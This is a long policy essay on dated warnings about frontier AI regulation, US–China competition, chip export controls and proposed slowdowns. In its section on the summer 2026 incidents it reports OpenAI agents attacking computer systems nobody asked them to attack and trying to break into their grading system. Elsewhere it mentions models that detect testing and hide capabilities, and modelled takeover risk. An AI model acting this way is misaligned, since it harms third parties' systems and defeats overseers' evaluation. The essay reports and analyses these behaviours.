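Several calls for action on AI in these years set a date, including the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A warning that time is running out can be checked afterwards if it gives a date. Three of the dated calls concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One came from a company that makes these models, and two were open letters.

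### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast." It urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, which put the deadline at the end of April 2026.

Anthropic predicted that AI models would soon pose real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About a year earlier it had said this might happen in two to three years, and it now thought the danger was substantially closer. It also predicted that governments that delayed might pass bad laws in a hurry, which would slow progress without preventing much harm.

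Anthropic's evidence was mostly test scores. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, the scores it cited rose from 2 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they rose from 39 to 77 per cent in ten months, while human experts scored 81. Anthropic admitted that AI models still gave would-be weapon makers only slightly more help than the internet and existing software did, but it said the difference was growing rapidly.

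These scores support the first prediction. They are weak evidence for the claim about a window, because a rising score can show that a danger is approaching without showing that a legislature will find it harder to act later. Anthropic did not name any process, such as entrenchment or diffusion, that would make a law passed in 2027 fail. It also did not explain why it chose eighteen months, although the date falls in the middle of the range that its earlier warning implied.

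Anthropic wanted a modest law that would require companies to publish their safety policies and risk test results, include some check on whether these were accurate, and encourage companies to adopt stronger policies. It preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it suggested state laws as a backstop.

### What had passed by the end of April 2026

| Legislature | Position on 30 April 2026 |
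|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act, passed in 2024 before Anthropic's warning; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines for breaking them from August 2026 |
| US Congress | No law on the safety of frontier models |

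California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's law is similar. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, a month before Anthropic's warning, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. This fits Kingdon's view that a political window can reopen.

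The main fight in Washington was over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in Europe from safety towards competitiveness. They attribute it to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the need for growth.

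The eighteen-month warning was a false alarm as a forecast about lawmaking. By the deadline, 30 April 2026, Anthropic had its backstop but not its first choice, and nothing happened that day to make a new law harder to pass. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "unique window of opportunity" for much stronger rules. He thought policymakers had become unusually willing to act because the risks were now plain and the public disliked leaving AI unregulated.

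Anthropic's warning can be read more charitably, because prevention is "proactive" only if it comes before the danger. On 7 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline, Anthropic published a technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Amodei says showed that frontier AI is a very real risk to cybersecurity. If the window was the time left to prepare for that risk, it closed almost exactly when Anthropic had predicted. California's law was the only one of the American laws above that was in force by then, and it required companies to disclose their precautions but not to have an outsider test a model before its release. There was still time to prepare for the risks from biological weapons and loss of control, which Amodei thinks may come next.

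Anthropic itself built the model that proved one of its predictions right. Its prediction about bad laws has not come true so far, and the laws that passed look much like the ones it asked for.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop.

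No company paused in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next major model.

The letter proposed a six-month pause but didn't predict when pausing would become impossible, so it can't be called a false alarm for missing a deadline. It is harder to say whether a pause would have achieved anything. Amodei (2026) argues in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

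Amodei thinks current models are different because they misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He now wants to slow down. He believes that even an extra year or two for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. On this view, a pause can come too early or too late, and is most useful when models are advanced enough that researchers can study the problem but not yet strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

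This is a good argument against pausing in 2023 to do alignment research, but the letter's signers also wanted time to write rules. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 produced usable safety rules within months despite having almost no data, and the NIH later relaxed them.

Amodei's June essay contains a reply to this. He argues that with an early, fixed list of safety requirements, unimportant items would very likely have taken up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks would have been missing from the list. He says Anthropic repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. A company can rewrite such a policy fairly easily, but a statute is much harder to change. The NIH's rules were guidelines attached to grants, which may be why they were so easy to correct.

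### Preserving options

In the same essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic had asked for so little in 2024. Policymakers then saw AI as something like a consumer app, and nobody knew what form its dangers would take. Safety advocates therefore concentrated on measures that would "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs. Such option-preserving measures are modest steps that keep a more demanding step possible later. Amodei writes that they were not enough but felt like all that was possible.

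The more burdensome step he now proposes is modelled on aircraft licensing. Qualified outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He thinks even stricter rules may be necessary fairly soon, but that designing them now would be a mistake.

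This is a sensible way to handle a technology whose effects are unclear, and it comes close to Collingridge's advice. But it fits poorly with the 2024 warning. If transparency was the right policy because nobody yet knew enough to do more, the reason for hurrying was to learn sooner, and Anthropic could have said so without announcing that a window was about to close. Amodei himself worries that policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. That delay would matter because a transparency law preserves the option to do more only if a legislature can act in time.

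### The evidence dilemma

The UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology. If they wait for it, they might be too late to act, but acting now means making large decisions without enough science.

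This is nearly Collingridge's dilemma, but the panel says waiting is dangerous because AI changes quickly rather than because it becomes entrenched. A study may describe models that companies have already replaced. The best models also now answer about 95 per cent of the questions on GPQA correctly, so the test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

The panel gives several other reasons for the lag. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose which results to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can detect testing, which could allow them to hide what they can do. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, are even harder to assess, especially when several interact.

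Even so, the panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because people can produce the evidence sooner. It recommends harder tests of agents in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Companies control the access that much of this work requires, which is a practical reason to pass disclosure laws early, even if nobody yet knows what stricter law should follow.

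Journalists made the panel sound more alarmed than it was. The panel wrote that the window for shared standards of evidence and global oversight "remains open", but The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reported a warning that the window was closing. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, also went further than the scientists, whose mandate keeps them from recommending policies. At the launch he told governments, "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel's own claim, that waiting for evidence might mean acting too late, has no date, so it is much harder to prove wrong.

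### Red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses or behaviours that every country would prohibit, with a way to enforce the ban. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes one of the organisers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, as saying the aim was to prevent large and possibly irreversible risks instead of reacting to a major incident.

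According to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, the campaign chose 2026 because AI was advancing fast. It mentions forecasts that AI systems might start copying themselves online, with a median estimate of around 2027, and lists several diplomatic meetings in 2026 where governments could have taken up the idea. It says even a UN resolution would have met the goal, which is a much lower bar than an enforceable treaty.

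With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on any red lines. UN human rights chief Volker Türk was still asking for them in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In late November, Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

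His request sets a new deadline about eleven months after the old one, for a different measure that will probably occupy the same diplomats. In the warnings about an Iranian bomb, later deadlines also replaced earlier ones. The red-lines date was set partly to get diplomats to act, so missing it shows that the necessary governments were unwilling to agree in 2026, but not that an agreement in 2028 would come too late.

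### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that such campaigns are unlikely to succeed in normal times. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has little reason to accept foreign limits. Checking an agreement might require outsiders to examine models' parameters and training, which China won't allow. Smaller countries want access to American or Chinese AI more than they want to restrain it.

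In their view, a crisis could change this. The Chernobyl accident led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 produced new international rules for banks. A visible disaster makes inaction look harmful and temporarily gives some officials the authority to overrule people who would normally block a decision. Because this opportunity lasts only until people turn their attention elsewhere, governments should have draft treaties, technical experts and emergency contacts ready beforehand.

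The policy analyst Anton Leicht had reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that it is nearly impossible to make meaningful international rules before advanced AI arrives, which is a stronger claim than the summary sometimes given of his view, that diplomats tried too early. One reason is a lack of incentives. Another is that treaties take years, and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is while they negotiate. Negotiators who start with deepfakes and copyright may find, halfway through, that their leaders now care about jobs or national security and no longer trust the earlier compromises. Leicht says this nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing.

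He expects narrow deals made in a hurry after something has gone wrong. His examples are the 1922 naval treaty, which the great powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He concedes that the Iran agreement is an awkward model because it did not last.

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency now. They disagree with Wilkinson and colleagues less than it appears, since Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis either and mostly advise on preparing for one. But relying on a crisis to prompt action assumes that the first one will be survivable. Parson set the same condition for letting regulation lag behind a technology, that nothing should collapse irreversibly in the meantime.

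### After the incidents of summer 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested these warnings. In the most serious incident, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet, a forecast that readers can check in 2027.

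Companies responded first. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI had paused training twice since July, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a blog post that also relays New York Times reporting. Parekh wrote at the end of September that governments had mostly been "debating, drafting and waiting". In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) saw the two leading AI powers moving further apart over the summer.

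In Signé's terms, the incidents opened an agenda window but not yet a decision window. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the speeches at the UN in September but said the situation called for practical solutions.

Leicht's pessimism about preventive treaties has held up well so far. The crisis theory is harder to judge. Its supporters can say that the incidents did too little harm to count as a crisis, and they would be right by their own definition, which requires concentrated harm. But under that definition, inaction after a near miss can't count against the theory, and the theory gives little reason to hope that near misses will be enough to prompt action.

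National politics may move sooner. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 40 sitting members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. They are still only about one member in thirteen. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, after a campaign in which candidates from both parties talked about AI. The Democrats take control in January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

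If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the incidents contributed. Howlett pointed out that elections open windows on a fixed schedule, and this election would have taken place without any crisis. Preparation would matter either way, and Anthropic already has a bill ready.

### Who gains from urgency

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company asks the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public that November.

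Karpf's objection to the outside evaluators is more specific. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and can punish the bank. Evaluators invited by a company would see colleagues earning several times their salary, and many would eventually apply for a job. Amodei's proposal partly meets this objection, since he also wants governments to require the same of other companies. Until they do, Anthropic's evaluators depend on Anthropic's permission.

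Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, had a conflict of interest. He had set up an AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date, and a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back the firms ahead of his.

Amodei answers that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He says Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture (shaping rules to its own advantage). In 2024 Anthropic also proposed that tests should quickly identify models too weak to be dangerous and spare them further delay, which would protect smaller competitors.

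Both sides can be right, because a company may profit from a warning that is also true. The profit motive is a reason to rely on the parts of the warning that outsiders can check. Anyone could look up the SWE-bench and GPQA scores that Anthropic cited in 2024, and the scores kept rising, as Anthropic had predicted. Anthropic also quoted the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that had tested models from several companies and found that they could supply expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. But readers could not check what Anthropic's internal testers reported about weapons-related tasks and cyberattacks.

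## The American lead over China in AI as a limit on delay

Amodei's proposal to slow down raises the question of what China would do in the meantime. A leading country can slow down on its own, but only until its rival catches up. It then has to speed up again, accept second place or reach a deal. For those who think the United States must stay ahead, the length of its lead therefore limits how much it can slow down on its own.

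If the United States is six months ahead and China keeps working at its present speed, the United States can halt for six months or work at half China's speed for a year before China catches up. Either way it gives up six months of progress, so spreading out the slowdown adds no delay.

If the United States slowed down, China would probably slow down too. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use methods that American researchers discovered. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months at China's present speed, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of that speed. The estimate is a guess, because nobody has seen Chinese companies work without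 American advances to learn from.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the lag use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and test. The best of these models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model to match the benchmark score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days before 3 December 2026, so he estimated the lag at about three months.

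The measured lag changes even when nobody improves a model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Measured by what China could build rather than what the public could download, the lag was only 52 days on 23 October.

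Averaging over several releases gives a steadier figure. *Open-weight models*, a page of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months on its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for a test they have seen, in which case the usual public scores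 understate the lag.

All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than public comparisons show.

The size of a lag also doesn't indicate whether the trailing model is already dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, the same Chinese model that was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A half-year lead over GLM 5.3 is therefore no longer much use for a measure meant to keep that ability out of most people's hands.

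### Counting computing power

The American advantage looks much larger when measured by computing power, or compute. The UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share at about three-quarters of the world total in July 2026 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. A year earlier, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave 77 and 12 per cent, or about six to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten to one. These ratios come from different counts, so they can't show whether China is gaining.

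A country with five times as much compute as another may have a much smaller lead in AI capability. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China can train a good model with a much smaller total. Its compute shortage matters more for serving customers, testing many approaches at once or running large numbers of AI agents.

Parrack argues that the lead in compute is the one that matters. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast because adding experiments and AI researchers brings diminishing returns. With that advantage, an American lab could give up part of its lead of a few months and regain it later. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

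Parrack's argument is persuasive about long competitions. It is weaker if AI research soon speeds up sharply, because systems built a few months apart could then differ greatly. National totals also count chips by location or owner, which may not match who uses them. American compute is divided among several rival companies, and China might pool its own. Parrack raises this last objection in one of his headings.

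### Controls on chips

The United States has tried to lengthen its lead with export controls since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, made versions that fell just within the limits. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected the gap in AI capability to widen if technical trends continued and the controls increasingly held China back.

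Figures from an older CNAS report give a rough estimate of how long chip controls could delay a developer. The report found that the cost of training a model of any given capability was falling about a thousandfold every five years, or fourfold a year, partly because of better chips and partly because of better algorithms, which need less compute for the same result. It also projected that by 2027, developers confined to older chips could face costs about ten times as high. At a fourfold fall each year, costs take about twenty months to drop tenfold. The delay should be even longer for China, because part of the fall comes from chips it can't buy.

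All the measured lags are much shorter than twenty months, which suggests that Chinese companies have paid the extra cost, found ways around the controls, or both. The controls haven't necessarily failed, since China might have caught up completely without them.

Chinese companies have had several ways to get advanced AI chips. Huawei makes the best-known Chinese ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. But CNAS researchers had just estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Smuggling may therefore have brought in nearly as many advanced chips as Huawei could make, and the smuggled chips were generally better.

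Huawei's chip manufacturer, SMIC, is held back by its equipment. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print tiny circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML has built the machines, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reports that SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer and that the chips perform worse. It describes 2027 and 2028 as the decisive years and forecasts that SMIC will still be catching up then.

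Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. China's lag grows between releases, so the longer wait could add months to it. The rule is too new for its effect to be known.

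Critics reply that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Huang wants to sell chips, but his point is reasonable, because Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia became customers of Huawei, and those sales help Huawei pay to develop better chips.

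But China was already trying to replace foreign chips. In 2015 it announced a plan to make more of its own, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying some chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell. Chinese chips are also much poorer substitutes than the foreign encryption programs that American companies complained about in the 1990s. Under the test of foreign availability, a control on chips still has some effect as long as Huawei can't match Nvidia in quality and quantity.

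The two sides are mostly arguing about different periods. If the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will come too late to matter, and the controls are worthwhile. If dangerous AI takes fifteen years, the United States may have used up its leverage early.

### What a waiting period would delay

The main new proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days. During it, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei wants to keep companies well short of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself, and it has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest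 stage of training, by at least six weeks.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these steps would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a separate run of the same model to look at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a different policy, a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable.

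| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
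| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid AI-driven progress in AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting period has a modest effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers would continue their work with the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The pretraining delay has even less effect because Anthropic's other research continues as before. Lifland thinks the modelled effect of that delay is slightly too small.

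A waiting period does more when progress is faster, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the AI models doing it, and that without a waiting period their ability would double every d months. With a waiting period of w months, researchers always use models from w months ago. If ability now doubles every D months, those models are weaker by a factor of 2^(w/D), so research is slower by the same factor. This gives

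D = d × 2^(w/D)

A two-month wait lengthens a doubling time of four months to about 5.2 months, an increase of 30 per cent. It lengthens a doubling time of one month to two months, which halves the pace of progress. A waiting period therefore works somewhat like a speed limit, because it slows progress only a little if AI research never accelerates and matters most if research accelerates uncontrollably.

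Lifland's estimates are much more elaborate but rest on some favourable assumptions. He assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models. His figures are also medians of wide ranges.

The underlying model's forecasts recently proved badly wrong. In early November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. They adjusted the model to fit METR's figure and now expect full automation of AI research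 in 2027, but they could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong.

The estimates are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates. It seems safe to conclude that a six-week delay to one training run does far less than a lasting limit on research, since the delay doesn't affect most of the research. The claim that the waiting period gains two months, rather than one or four, deserves much less confidence.

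*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei was thinking of competition, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still barely change when the world gets dangerous AI.

### Is a year enough?

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain it. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

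The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for a year or so at most, and that this is far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

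The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Lifland admits that Amodei never explicitly says a domestic slowdown would be enough, and Amodei's September essay called for coordination with China. But the two also disagree about how hard alignment is, which the length of the American lead cannot settle. The AI Futures Project assumes, purely for illustration, that racing ahead at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a well-run domestic slowdown, with the United States still ahead of China, would reduce this to about 40 per cent. That would be a huge improvement, but the remaining risk would not be very small.

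Amodei's proposals also fall short of the extra year or two that he hoped for in September. As Gould and Bostock point out, a 60-day wait would gain about four months. To get a year, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or Congress would have to add something like the cap on research compute.

The cap would use up roughly the whole American lead, if the AI Futures Project is right that China would need a year to catch up. Larsen and Dean think even the cap would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement. They value the lead mainly because it leaves time for an agreement, so the slowdown is a way to preserve options.

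Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its advantage in compute. The atomic negotiations of 1946 are a poor precedent for this, since they failed while the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons. But a country that fears being overtaken is also unlikely to agree to slow down.

### How secure is the lead?

The United States can keep its lead only if it can protect its models from theft. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase most of it overnight by stealing a model's parameters or training methods. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training methods for an AI that automates research, and perhaps the model itself.

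If they are right, racing ahead could shorten the American lead, because each improvement would soon reach China. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies that slowed their research and hurried to improve their security might end up further ahead when it mattered. That depends on the companies using the time for security. Amodei gives security as one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's six-week delay.

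Slowing down may also lose less time than it appears to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and he thinks a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. This is plausible for one company, but it has little bearing on whether the United States could slow down for a year.

### Does a lead decide much?

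*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the influential series *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that every month of lead would matter for safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks that people who worry about a Chinese lead have asserted the danger more than demonstrated it. He asks which capabilities they mean, how large the lead would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model does not automatically produce a better army, because an army also needs factories, energy, engineers and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

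The atomic monopoly supports some of Bauschard's scepticism, since it lasted far longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI models and still gave the United States no convincing way to win a war. But bombs and bombers were scarce then, whereas a country with plenty of chips could put a new AI model to work quickly. The sceptics' case is strong for a three-month lead on today's benchmarks, but it is harder to apply if AI progress accelerates in a way nobody has yet seen.

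Someone who doubts that a short lead is decisive has less reason to fear losing it through delay. If the United States could survive being a few months behind, it could slow down for longer than its lead lasts.

### Sabotage by the side that is behind

If China expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage, it might try to disable American AI projects instead of waiting to catch up. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each state would hold back from trying to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

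Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state might escalate against a rival's AI projects. It would begin by spying on them, then covertly damage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them. They believe this threat largely exists already, because data centres are large and vulnerable. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance what they would attack and why, to build data centres away from cities, and to let one another see more of what they are doing.

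The underlying logic is the commitment problem behind preventive wars, and the earlier cases of preventive attack suggest some objections:

- A rival may not see the danger in time. Satellites can find data centres, but they cannot show whether the company inside has made a breakthrough in its methods.
- Nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test is a single event, whereas Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum that begins with AI helping to write ordinary code.
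- Sabotage may gain little time. A company can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy and move work between data centres. An attack could also drive the work into hiding, as Israel's raid on Osirak did in Iraq.
- Bombing would be extremely dangerous. Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria hit countries without nuclear weapons, but China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities.

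Defenders of the idea can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A company may be more cautious if it knows that a foreign state might ruin a training run worth billions of dollars, even if that state would never drop a bomb. This makes the milder threats fairly believable. It is much harder to believe that covert sabotage could hold back a determined government for years, and harder still to believe that either side would start a war over evidence as ambiguous as a benchmark score.

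The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use for threats against compute. A long agreement to slow down would leave both countries with large stocks of chips not being used to improve AI, so if the agreement collapsed, progress could suddenly become very fast. *AI 2040* therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips. Both governments would have to agree to this first, but their agreement would make it less likely to surprise them than sabotage during a race.

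Powell's model of war suggests that a slower pace might make sabotage less tempting, because it would give China longer to adjust. But a slowdown that the United States designs to preserve its lead offers China limited reassurance, because the Americans intend to speed up again whenever China gets close.

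## Whether governments could still halt frontier AI development

A long slowdown would need an agreement that the United States and China could each verify. Their governments might not want one until the danger looks much worse than it does today, and by then they might be unable to enforce it. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026 by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose this option. Barnett counts the option as preserved if major governments could still restrict further frontier development enough once they saw it as unacceptably risky. He does not assess how likely they are to want to.

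To answer, he has to assume a particular way of halting AI. He uses a draft treaty he wrote with three MIRI colleagues in November 2025.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits compute, which inspectors can measure.

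| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
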